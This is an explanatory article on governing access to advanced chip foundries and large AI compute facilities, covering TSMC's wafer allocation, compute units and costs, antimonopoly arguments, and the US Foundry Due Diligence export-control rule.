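# Governance of access to advanced chip fabrication and large compute facilities

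## Why access is scarce and what an access rule must settle

Governance of access to advanced chip fabrication and large compute facilities covers who may have a chip made in the most advanced factories and who may run work on the largest AI computers. Compute means computing power. The rules appear in company contracts, the application procedures of public supercomputing centres, and laws such as export controls. They matter because demand for this capacity far exceeds supply, and adding more takes years and costs tens of billions of dollars.

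### From a design to a working machine

Engineers design an AI chip's circuits in software. A foundry is a company that manufactures other firms' designs in fabs, factories that make chips on silicon wafers. To fit a design to a particular fab, engineers need its process design kit, a set of confidential files describing what the fab's production process can make. The foundry chooses who receives the kit, so it can shut a designer out long before any chip is made. Once the engineers finish the design, they send it to the foundry for manufacture, a step called the tape-out.

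The fab then builds the circuits on a wafer 300 millimetres across. According to the McKinsey Global Institute, this takes hundreds of tightly controlled steps, in repeating cycles of printing a pattern with light (lithography), laying down thin films, implanting ions, heating, etching, cleaning and polishing. Workers test the finished wafer, cut it into individual dies and package them.

Packaging is a routine last stage for an ordinary chip but a separate bottleneck for an AI chip, because the processor die has to sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that other companies make. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that dominates the business, joins the two with a technique called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The research group Epoch AI estimates that the processor die goes through the fab about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and through packaging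 about 8 weeks before. The finished chips then go into servers in a data centre, which needs enough electricity and cooling to run them and a network fast enough for thousands of chips to work on one job.

### Who controls each step

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, and the other large designers are Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. TSMC makes chips for all five companies except Huawei, which US export controls cut off from the foundry.

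Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share of the foundry market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier. Samsung had 6% and China's SMIC 5%. These figures include older and simpler chips, so they understate TSMC's hold on AI chips. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced processes alone at about 90%. Leading-edge chips are those made with the most advanced process in volume production at the time, and only TSMC and Samsung run foundries that produce them at scale. Both depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory.

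The main constraint in this chain changes over time. In 2025 the four largest designers that use TSMC used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies, so Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main constraints on AI chips that year. By the second quarter of 2026 wafers were also scarce, because demand for AI processors kept TSMC's 5/4 and 3 nanometre lines fully booked, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). A rule that guaranteed only wafer capacity could therefore leave a customer with dies that nobody has room to package. TSMC is largely free to decide, as a commercial matter, which customers to serve first when capacity is short.

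Ownership of the finished machines is somewhat less concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Compute is also concentrated by country, with the United States accounting for 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 and China for about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

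### What a fab and a data centre cost

People often quote $20 billion for a new leading-edge fab. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, rejects that figure and suggests $55 billion or more. Other estimates fall in between:

- The consultancy IBS put a 2 nanometre fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month at about $28 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*.
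- Samsung expected to invest $37 billion in its Texas fabs, a sum that covers work in two towns and appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).
- TSMC's 1.4 nanometre plant in Taiwan, due to reach mass production in 2028, carries a price of $48.5 billion in TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab*.

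These sums cover different things, so they are not directly comparable, but very few companies could afford even the lowest. One fab is also not enough to compete. TSMC spent nearly $240 billion on capacity over ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

New capacity also takes a long time to build, even with enough money. The McKinsey Global Institute found that fabs in Taiwan and mainland China usually start initial production 12 to 16 months after construction begins, compared with about 24 months in the United States and Europe. Those times exclude design and permits, and the institute's cost model is for an older 28 nanometre process, so leading-edge fabs probably take at least as long. American projects have fallen well behind schedule. The Congressional Research Service records that TSMC moved its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because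 it lacked workers who could install the equipment, and that Micron moved its first New York fab from 2028 to 2030. Samsung and TSMC also delayed other fabs while they waited for federal money.

Analysts size data centres by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre estimates puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the New Carlisle site would cost about $39 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier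 Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives times of 1 to 3.6 years, some of them projected, from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total facility power. But even a company that can build a data centre in a year still has to get chips for it from the same few fabs.

### Counting compute

Rules about compute commonly use three units. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and regulators measure the size of an AI training run in total FLOP. An H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware with the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a thousand TPUv7s count as about 2,300 H100-equivalents.

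The units convert into one another, roughly. Epoch AI takes the H100's peak speed as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. One H100-hour is then at most

1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 ≈ 7.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Suppose a university team wants 200,000 H100-hours. At the chip's peak 8-bit speed, that is 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Real jobs never reach the peak, and at 40% of it the total is about 5.7 × 10²³. Using 16-bit numbers roughly halves the chip's speed, which halves the total. A limit in chip-hours and a limit in FLOP can therefore treat the same job differently, so a rule must state which unit it uses and at what precision.

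Another weakness of H100-equivalents, acknowledged in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, is that they rest on specifications on paper. The unit ignores memory and the links between chips, which both matter a great deal for running AI models. Epoch AI found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by a newer index that includes them, while plain compute grew 2.6-fold.

Access is scarce for the team because it has no way to ask for compute, even though the amount it needs is trivial for the owner of a large site. The 200,000 chip-hours would take a little over eight days on a machine with 1,000 H100s. Meta's Prometheus site, which had about 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 by Epoch AI's count, could supply them in about sixteen minutes.

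### Compute as a tool of government

Most current proposals for governing AI through its hardware go back to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They were not the first, and they credit T. Hwang with having raised the subject in 2018. Their starting point is that anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, while chips are physical objects. Large clusters are hard to hide, a seller can refuse to supply a chip, computing power is easy to measure, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. From these properties the paper derives three uses of compute governance:

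- Visibility is the ability to see who is developing what. Cloud companies might have to report large training runs, for example, or governments might keep an international register of AI chips.
- Allocation is the ability to influence which AI systems get built, when and by whom, for instance by giving cheap compute to research that benefits the public.
- Enforcement is the ability to make people follow the rules, for instance with hardware that several parties must unlock before a risky training run can start.

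In the narrower sense used at computing centres, "allocation" means the decision to give one project a stated amount of compute or, at a foundry, of fab capacity.

Sastry and colleagues offer these as possibilities, and they disagree among themselves about which are desirable. They warn that controls could reduce privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate too much power in too few hands. They also note that some dangerous models need little compute, and that controls give people a reason to evade them. Such evasion already happens, and buyers whom sellers refuse to supply sometimes get chips through smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate equal to about a third of the country's compute.

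Two of the paper's safeguards bear directly on access: excluding small-scale compute from controls, and attaching both substantive and procedural protections to every control. An access rule must still specify the procedures for a particular fab or machine.

### Five questions for any access rule

The hypothetical university team described earlier has six members and a $400,000 grant. It has designed a small chip that should run language models on less electricity, and it wants forty copies made. After that, it wants the 200,000 chip-hours to train models suited to the chip. Both requests raise the same five questions.

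1. Who may apply? The foundry may deal only with companies that order in volume. The computing centre may accept only researchers employed in its own country. Two of the six are foreign students, and either body may refuse to let them see the files or log in.
2. Who decides, and by what procedure? At the foundry it may be a sales manager, who owes the team no explanation. At the computing centre it may be a panel that conducts merit review, judging applications by the quality of the proposed work instead of by price. The team will also want to know if it can count on due process: published criteria, notice, reasons for a refusal, a time limit and a way to appeal.
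3. Who pays? The owner may charge what the use costs it, in full or in part, which is called cost recovery. A public body may charge nothing. A regulator may add a review fee for its own work in examining the application.
4. What does somebody check or approve in advance? The foundry checks that its process can make the design. A government may want to know what the chip is for and where the forty copies will end up. With pre-approval, the team clears its design or its members once, and later requests need little fresh review.
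5. Who gets support? If the team cannot pay, it may get a subsidy, free machine time or a place on a shared wafer run, in which several projects put small designs on one wafer and split the cost. It may need help of another kind as well, since nobody in it has ever taken a chip through tape-out.

A good answer to one of these questions often makes the answer to another worse. Security is one example. Foundries guard their process design kits from theft, and governments worry about where chips go. Vetting people one by one is slow and expensive, and it is cheaper to exclude whole categories of applicant. Such exclusions are more likely to affect a university team with foreign students than a large company with a compliance department.

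Charging fees is fast because selling machine time doesn't require a committee. But a rough calculation suggests that full cost recovery would use up much of the team's grant. Epoch AI models the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, including capital, at $8.5 million per megawatt. SpaceX's Colossus 2, with about 946 megawatts, has a projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, an H100-equivalent-hour would cost a little over 80 cents if every chip were busy all year and the owner made no profit. The 200,000 hours would then cost about $165,000, or two-fifths of the grant, before the team had paid for any chips. A large company could easily pay that fee. If the centre waives it, more people will apply than the machine can serve, and somebody will have to choose among them.

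Choosing applicants carefully takes time, and hardware ages in the meantime. The median time from the release of a leading AI chip to the last notable model trained on it is about two years, according to Epoch AI, so a twelve-month review uses up about half of that. More reviewers would shorten the wait, but someone has to pay them, and a review fee passes the cost back to applicants. Pre-approval helps those who apply often. The first clearance takes as much work for a team that will make one chip as for a company that will make fifty, but only the company can spread that work over many chips.

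## How TSMC shares out its most advanced capacity

TSMC allocates its leading-edge wafers through private contracts. It doesn't design or sell chips of its own, and in 2025 it made 12,682 products for 534 customers, according to its annual report. The contracts are confidential, so most of what outsiders know about how TSMC allocates wafers comes from its quarterly calls with investors. On those calls, executives say much more about how they estimate demand than about how they choose between customers when they can't meet it.

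### The steps to a finished chip

A new customer first has to persuade TSMC to take it on. TSMC needs to know what the chip is, how many wafers it will take, whether the designer can afford to finish it, and whether the law allows the sale. Legality can be hard to establish. Taipei Times (2025) reported that AI chips made by TSMC had reached US-sanctioned Huawei through intermediaries, and that TSMC told shareholders it has limited knowledge of who ends up using its products. This gives TSMC a good reason to prefer customers it already knows.

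The customer then signs a confidentiality agreement and receives the process design kit. Changing foundry after this point is expensive, because engineers would have to redo much of the design for another process. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a customer needs about five years in all to learn the technology, run test chips and prepare capacity with TSMC. Large customers therefore start early. In July 2026 customers were already taping out designs for the 1.4 nanometre process, two years before volume production. A company that first approaches TSMC in 2028 will find that TSMC has already planned the factory around other customers' products.

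The customer then forecasts how many wafers it will want over several years. Wei doesn't take these numbers at face value. He told investors he believes each customer is honest, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth", because every chief executive plans to win. So TSMC also asks its customers' customers, mainly cloud companies, and checks the progress of their data centres down to the racks. By October it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at American sites, according to the Chinese transcript of the call in 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. Manufacturing Dive reports that cloud companies also contact TSMC directly to request capacity. Unlike a chip designer backed by a cloud company, the university team with its forty chips has no advocate and no building site to show.

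TSMC may want a prepayment or a long-term commitment as well as a forecast. A prepayment is cash that the customer pays before production and gets back as a credit against later wafer bills, while a long-term commitment is a promise to buy a stated volume or pay a penalty. TSMC took prepayments during the chip shortage of 2021, but it hardly needs customers' cash to build fabs now. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned about NT$920 billion in cash from operations, spent NT$443 billion on capital investment, and held cash and securities worth $126 billion. A prepayment is now useful mainly as evidence that the customer believes its forecast.

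Then TSMC assigns slots, meaning wafer starts on a particular line at a particular time. It has some say over the mix of products as well as the number of wafers. Asked in July about the balance between AI accelerators and ordinary processors (CPUs), Wei said TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers to get the ratio right. AI data centres need both, and both use the same leading-edge lines, so more wafers for one can leave the other short.

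Finally, the customer needs packaging. If TSMC has no room, the customer must wait or find another packaging company. Some products also need so much testing that testers have become a bottleneck. Wei said TSMC shifts investment between wafers, packaging and testing depending on where the shortage is.

### Who holds the capacity

TSMC's ten largest customers accounted for 68% of its revenue in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 76% in 2024, according to its report for 2024. The remaining 24% in 2024, about $21.6 billion, came from some 500 other customers. They spent an average of about $43 million each, roughly a hundred times the university team's whole grant.

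TSMC's largest customer paid it NT$726.9 billion ($23.2 billion) in 2025, according to a Taiwan News article that user nl (2026) reposted on the SemiWiki forum. That was 19% of TSMC's revenue, up from 12% a year earlier. TSMC calls this customer "client A", and press reports identify it as Nvidia. "Client B", presumably Apple, paid about NT$645 billion, and the two together made up 36% of revenue.

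TSMC doesn't publish which customers have booked which lines. The table lists the presumed main customers at the start of 2026, from heise's *Chip manufacturing*. The packaging row instead lists the four designers that used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025.

| Line | Main customers | State of capacity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | AMD, once volume production builds up | Growing fast; TSMC expects yearly capacity to more than double in 2027 |
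| 3 nm | Apple, Intel, Qualcomm, MediaTek | Full in the second quarter; four more fabs due in 2027 and 2028 |
| 5/4 nm | Nvidia | Full in the second quarter; TSMC is converting some tools to 3 nm |
| CoWoS packaging | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Too little to meet demand |

Wei said on a call in July that packaging was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth". An analyst on the call suggested that demand for 3 nanometre and newer chips was 30% to 50% above supply, and asked if the true figure was larger. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap very big. By October he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. TSMC nevertheless expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even after allowing for data centres that lack power or money, according to a report on the same call by 박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요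 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*.

High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, accounts for nearly all of TSMC's recent revenue growth. Its share of revenue rose from 61% in the first quarter of 2026 to 68% in the third, while the share from smartphones fell from 26% to 21%. Over the same period, quarterly revenue from high-performance computing grew by about $9.9 billion and quarterly revenue from smartphones by about $0.5 billion. This doesn't prove that TSMC favours AI customers, since expensive memory has also weakened demand for phones, and revenue depends on prices as well as the number of wafers sold.

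On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that although capacity was tight, "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* argues, however, that the shortage lets TSMC be selective about which demand it serves. Chen's *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (2026) cites supply-chain sources who say the company has become more open about its bargaining power. Both accounts could be right. TSMC may treat two customers with equally credible orders alike, yet give nearly all of its advanced capacity to the same ten companies because it judges orders by their credibility and size. Outsiders cannot check this because the contracts are secret.

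### What a small or refused customer can do

A small customer's access to TSMC depends heavily on the process it needs. Most of TSMC's older lines are not short of capacity. The exceptions Wei named in July are the lines that make sensors and power management chips, which AI data centres need in large numbers. A small team can usually use the older lines through a design-service company that already works with TSMC, or through a shared wafer run.

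On a leading-edge line the same team may get a design kit and a few test chips, if TSMC agrees, but it is very unlikely to get a guaranteed volume, a say in the schedule or reserved CoWoS capacity. A full set of leading-edge masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, costs millions of dollars, and a small order needs nearly as much legal checking and engineering support as a large one. TSMC would therefore have little reason to take the team on even if half its lines stood idle. The order would use very little wafer capacity. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for more than 600 chips of 100 square millimetres, so all forty copies would fit on a small part of one wafer.

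A customer that TSMC refuses can't appeal. TSMC doesn't have to give reasons or answer by a certain date, and a designer without a contract can't sue for breach. It can go elsewhere, but this works much better for big companies. Analysts on the April call pointed out that Tesla had signed deals with Samsung and that Samsung also makes an AI chip, the LPU, for Nvidia. Customers short of packaging can try Intel, whose competing technology Wei says he welcomes, since TSMC can sell more wafers if Intel packages some of the dies. Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chipmaking project, Terafab, and TSMC is now in talks about using Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC runs the factory. A start-up can't threaten to build a fab, and if it asks Samsung instead, Samsung is just as free to refuse.

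### The case for leaving it to the market

The economic argument for the present system is that capacity should go to whoever can do the most with it, and that the best available evidence of this is what customers will pay and commit to. A company that signs for two years of wafers has put its own money behind its forecast, whereas a committee reading applications would have to guess which applicants could use the capacity best. TSMC also has a strong reason to check that demand is real, for instance by counting customers' server racks, because it bears the loss if its fabs end up empty.

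The profits also pay for expansion. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, compared with $101 billion over the previous three years combined. It has nearly 20 fabs under construction and has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion. Only new fabs can end a shortage, and a regulator that held down prices or told TSMC whom to serve would make them riskier to build.

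TSMC also lacks the usual motive for shutting companies out, which is to protect its own products from rivals, because it sells no chips of its own. If anything, it gains from having many customers, because a single customer that accounts for a fifth of its revenue can bargain hard.

I think the standard case for markets doesn't justify how TSMC allocates its wafers, because price doesn't decide who gets them. If it did, TSMC would raise its prices until the queue disappeared, and Wei has told investors that he won't do this. He said in July that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase, and that he wants them to succeed. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% that quarter, and he joked that he envied a memory maker's 86%. At TSMC's prices, customers want far more wafers than exist, so its managers have to choose among companies that are all willing to pay. They may choose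 well, but any defence of the system has to rest on their judgement.

Willingness to pay is also a poor measure of value for some users. A university that publishes its chip design may create a lot of value that it can't charge for. And a large buyer might book more packaging than it needs partly to keep it from a rival, which would benefit the buyer at everyone else's expense.

The argument about expansion is sound but incomplete, because a dominant supplier can earn more by building a little too slowly. Scarcity keeps its margins high and its production lines full. In October, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its investment budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). This is weak evidence of deliberate restraint, because equipment is scarce, a fab takes two to three years to build and another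 one or two to reach full output, and TSMC expects to invest far more over the next three years than over the last three.

### Common carriers and essential facilities

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two American law professors, make the opposing case in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a few companies control several layers of the AI industry, from chips to cloud computing to models, and that governments should regulate those layers with the tools developed for railways, telephones and other utilities. One such tool is a duty not to discriminate among customers. They worry that a company that controls something everybody needs also controls who can compete in every business that depends on it.

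Such a duty could come from two bodies of law. One is common carrier law, which requires a business that offers its service to the public to serve anyone who asks, at a reasonable price and without unjust discrimination. American law has imposed this duty on railways since 1887 and on telephone companies since 1934. If a legislature made TSMC a common carrier, TSMC would have to publish its terms, supply the design kit to any lawful customer who met them, and charge similar customers similar prices. It could still refuse a design that its process cannot make.

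The essential-facility doctrine belongs to competition law and works case by case. A court orders a monopolist to share something that rivals can't do without. The classic American example is a 1912 ruling against a group of railways that controlled the bridges and terminals at St. Louis, which the Supreme Court made them open to other railways on equal terms. In 1983 a federal appeals court, in a case between the telephone companies MCI and AT&T, set out four things that a plaintiff must show:

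- A monopolist controls the facility.
- A competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it.
- The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
- The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

A start-up refused by TSMC could probably show the first two, given TSMC's market share and the cost of a leading-edge fab. The claim fails on the third because the start-up designs chips and TSMC doesn't, so they are not competitors. It also fails on the fourth whenever the production lines are full. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical of the doctrine, and pointed out in 2004 that it had never formally recognised it.

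European law is somewhat more promising. It expressly forbids a dominant company to put some customers at a competitive disadvantage by giving them worse conditions for equivalent transactions, even if the company doesn't compete with them. But an order for one wafer is hardly equivalent to an order for a hundred thousand. In a 2025 case about an app for Google's in-car system, the EU's Court of Justice also made it easier to challenge a dominant company's refusal to give access to a digital platform it had built for others to use. TSMC built its fabs for others to use as well, but a factory with a fixed number of wafer starts is very different from a digital platform.

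### Equal terms in a shortage

The traditional duty to serve has an exception for lack of room. An innkeeper with no free beds may turn a traveller away, and a foundry with no free slots could do the same. The duty alone would therefore not guarantee customers any capacity during a shortage, when they most need it, so the law would also need a rule for dividing the available capacity among them.

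The obvious rule, cutting every order by the same proportion, would encourage customers to inflate forecasts that TSMC already has to discount for optimism. Suppose a line can make 100 wafers a week, and three customers need 60, 60 and 30. Orders total 150, so each customer gets two-thirds of what it asked for, or 40, 40 and 20. If the smallest customer instead claims to need 60, orders rise to 180 and each customer gets about 33. The small customer then has more than it can use, and the two honest ones have each lost nearly 7 wafers, so next time they will exaggerate too.

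American oil pipelines show that the problem has workable solutions. They are common carriers, and shippers often ask for more space than a line has. Operators then divide the space by a published formula, often based on each shipper's past volumes, which makes it pointless to exaggerate a request. Because such a formula favours established shippers, regulators have generally expected about a tenth of the capacity to stay open to those without long-term contracts.

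Wafers are much harder to divide than oil because barrels are largely interchangeable, while each chip design needs its own masks and a period of adjustment before enough of the chips on a wafer work. TSMC would also have to balance processors against accelerators, and a formula based on past orders would keep the old split just as demand was changing.

Applying the same terms to every customer can also burden some more than others. Suppose TSMC asked every customer to deposit $50 million two years ahead. Financing the deposit would cost about $5 million for a large company that borrows at 5% a year, and $22 million for a start-up whose investors expect a return of 20% a year.

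A narrower duty looks more practical to me. TSMC could publish the criteria it uses, answer applications by a deadline, give reasons for refusals, and take back reserved slots that a customer doesn't use. It could also set aside a small share for newcomers. In a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, one-thousandth of the yearly output is 600 wafers, which would supply many teams that need forty chips each while large customers barely noticed. Somebody would still have to pay for the masks and the engineers, so a set-aside without a subsidy would help funded start-ups much more than universities.

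### Which country could impose a duty

Taiwan has the clearest legal power. Most of TSMC's fabs are there, and Taiwan's Fair Trade Act forbids abuse by monopolies and unjustified discrimination that is likely to restrain competition. Under the Act, a company with half of its market can be treated as a monopoly. But Taiwan has little reason to use this power to help foreign customers that TSMC refuses. North American customers supplied 75% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to TSMC's *Operating Results Review*, so a strict duty would put Taiwan's most important company under a regulator largely to settle disputes among American companies.

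The European Union can act against foreign companies whose conduct has substantial effects in Europe, and can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover. For TSMC, whose 2025 revenue was $122 billion, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion, a serious threat. But the EU would first have to show that TSMC had treated a comparable customer worse without good reason, and TSMC nearly always has a reason during a shortage.

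The United States has the most leverage over TSMC, through its American customers, its Arizona fabs and the American technology in its equipment. The US government already limits which chip designers TSMC may serve, and attaches a condition on foundry capacity to some AI chip exports. But forbidding a sale is much simpler than compelling one. Officials enforcing a ban have to find out whether a chip went to the wrong buyer, while officials enforcing equal treatment would have to judge prices, volumes, delivery dates and engineering support for thousands of products, mostly in factories across the Pacific. And if the US government used its leverage to move American companies up the queue, Taiwan, the EU and Japan could ask for the same for their own companies, and TSMC could not give them all priority.

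A government that helps pay for a fab can avoid much of this by writing access terms into the grant. The United States could ask for published criteria and a small share of Arizona capacity reserved for newcomers, without claiming any authority over Taiwan. But TSMC introduces each new process in Taiwan first, close to its research teams, so newcomers would get their guaranteed share only after the process was no longer the newest.

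## The US rule on which chip designers foundries may serve

The main American limit on whom TSMC may serve is the Foundry Due Diligence rule. The US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued it in January 2025. A foundry must presume that any chip it makes on an advanced process is a restricted AI chip, which it may need a licence to ship, unless a party that the US government trusts vouches otherwise. The rule applies to fabs in Taiwan and South Korea because US export law covers many chips made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, which leading-edge fabs use.

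### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Huawei has been under a strict US export ban since 2020. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors. TSMC had made the dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company. John Moolenaar (2026), chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in a letter to the bureau that Sophgo had ordered the wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. Citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, he wrote that the wafers from 2023 and 2024 were worth roughly $500 million and held millions of dies. Sophgo said in 2024 that it had never done business with Huawei. According to Moolenaar, TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty and has cut ties with other companies over similar concerns.

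Since October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had already told foundries to investigate any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The bureau (2025) explained that this guidance was not enough because chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits, and because a customer could order dies just under 50 billion transistors and have another company combine several in one package. Some contracts stopped the foundry from analysing the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from a design file anyway. The bureau therefore based the new rule on the production process, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors in the finished package, which the foundry and the packaging company can check between them.

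### What the foundry must presume

The rule covers logic chips made on a 16/14 nanometre process or anything newer, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced processes use. When a foundry or packaging company ships such a chip, it must presume that the chip is for data centres and falls under entry 3A090.a of the US control list. That entry covers chips that meet either of two tests:

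- a total processing performance of at least 4,800
- a total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92

Total processing performance is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Performance density is that figure divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. The H100's peak 8-bit speed gives it a total processing performance of 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, more than three times the first limit. The density test catches small, fast chips. For example, a chip with a total processing performance of 1,600 fails the test if its die is smaller than about 270 square millimetres.

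Most chips made on these processes are far below the limits. The rule still initially presumes that a phone processor made at 3 nanometres is an AI chip, and a customer's assurance that it isn't one is not enough by itself to overcome that presumption.

### Three ways to overcome the presumption

The original rule gave foundries and packaging companies three ways to show that a chip was not restricted.

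1. The designer vouches for the chip. If the designer is "approved" or "authorized", it can supply a datasheet or a statement showing that the chip's performance is below the limits.
2. The foundry counts the transistors. It must package the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It then attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
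3. An approved packaging company counts the transistors and attests to the same limit. The bureau's first list had 24 such companies, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung, Intel and TSMC itself.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for shipments in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text published in January 2025 gives no figure for 2028.

The count includes every advanced logic die in the package, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting one large chip into four small ones and joining them later. A company can calculate the count quickly by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. This usually overstates the total, so a die that passes is safely under the limit. For a borderline die, the company can estimate the number from the design file with standard software.

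The two counting methods originally depended only on the chip and on who packaged it. Even a Chinese designer could use them for a small chip if it was packaged outside China.

### Approved and authorized designers

The regulations name the approved designers. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and Qualcomm, but also Boeing, Honeywell and the payments company Block. A foundry may rely on an approved designer's account of a chip's performance, but the designer's AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, remain restricted.

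A designer that wants to join the list emails a request to the bureau. The designer must describe its ownership and any ties to governments or armed forces, list the advanced chips it expects to design with their performance and intended uses, and explain how it will keep records. Someone with authority to bind the company signs a promise to comply, and the company agrees to let US officials inspect it. The rule sets no application fee. A company with its headquarters or its ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an arms embargo cannot apply.

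The End-User Review Committee, a group of several US government agencies, decides whether to approve each applicant. It considers the applicant's record on export controls, its relationships with other companies, its ability to prevent diversion and misuse of computing resources, and the export controls of its home country. A refused applicant may reapply, and refusal creates no new licence requirement. The committee can also suspend or revoke an approval.

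Authorized designers are an intermediate group, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* points out that no list of them exists. To qualify, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in US Country Group A:1 or A:5, such as Japan or the Netherlands. It must also have no ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and it must agree to supply the foundry with information to pass on to the bureau.

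The foundry fills in a vetting form of 21 yes-or-no questions about each authorized designer. Some are about whether the company is real, such as whether it lacks a website or gives a phone number from another country. Others are about whether its managers overlap with those of a blacklisted company, whether it is ordering more than a firm of its size would need, or whether it is paying too much. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag, which it must investigate before going ahead. Some honest start-ups will have to explain a "yes", for instance because a foreign investor is paying the bill.

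Each quarter, the foundry sends the bureau a report containing the form, the designer's contact details, and the name and quantity of each restricted or presumed-restricted chip it sold to that designer. The report is due 30 days after the quarter ends. Foundries do not have to file these reports for approved designers.

Authorized status was meant to be temporary. Until a cut-off date, originally 13 April 2026, designers that met the conditions had the status without applying for approval. After that date, a designer has it only if it has applied to become approved, and loses it 180 days after submitting the application. The committee does not have to decide within those 180 days, so a designer can lose its status just because the committee is slow.

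### Doubt, delay and a narrower rule

In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which was also issued in January 2025 and would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. This cast doubt on the foundry rule, which depended on the same requirement. A foundry could have argued that it was free to ship even a presumed AI chip to most countries, because no licence requirement was in force.

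The doubt lasted about eighteen months. In August 2026 Moolenaar asked the bureau either to confirm that foundries still needed licences or to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule formally and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries. As far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. If so, the doubt did little harm in practice, although a foundry accused of breaking the rule could have cited that doubt in its defence.

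The bureau had meanwhile treated the rule as in force. Six days before the April cut-off, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off to 31 December 2026. The bureau said designers needed more time to apply and it needed more time to process applications. It expected the extension to produce 75 more requests for its opinion and 20 more approved designers, which would take the original list from 33 to 53. Those numbers come from a paperwork estimate, not a count of approvals.

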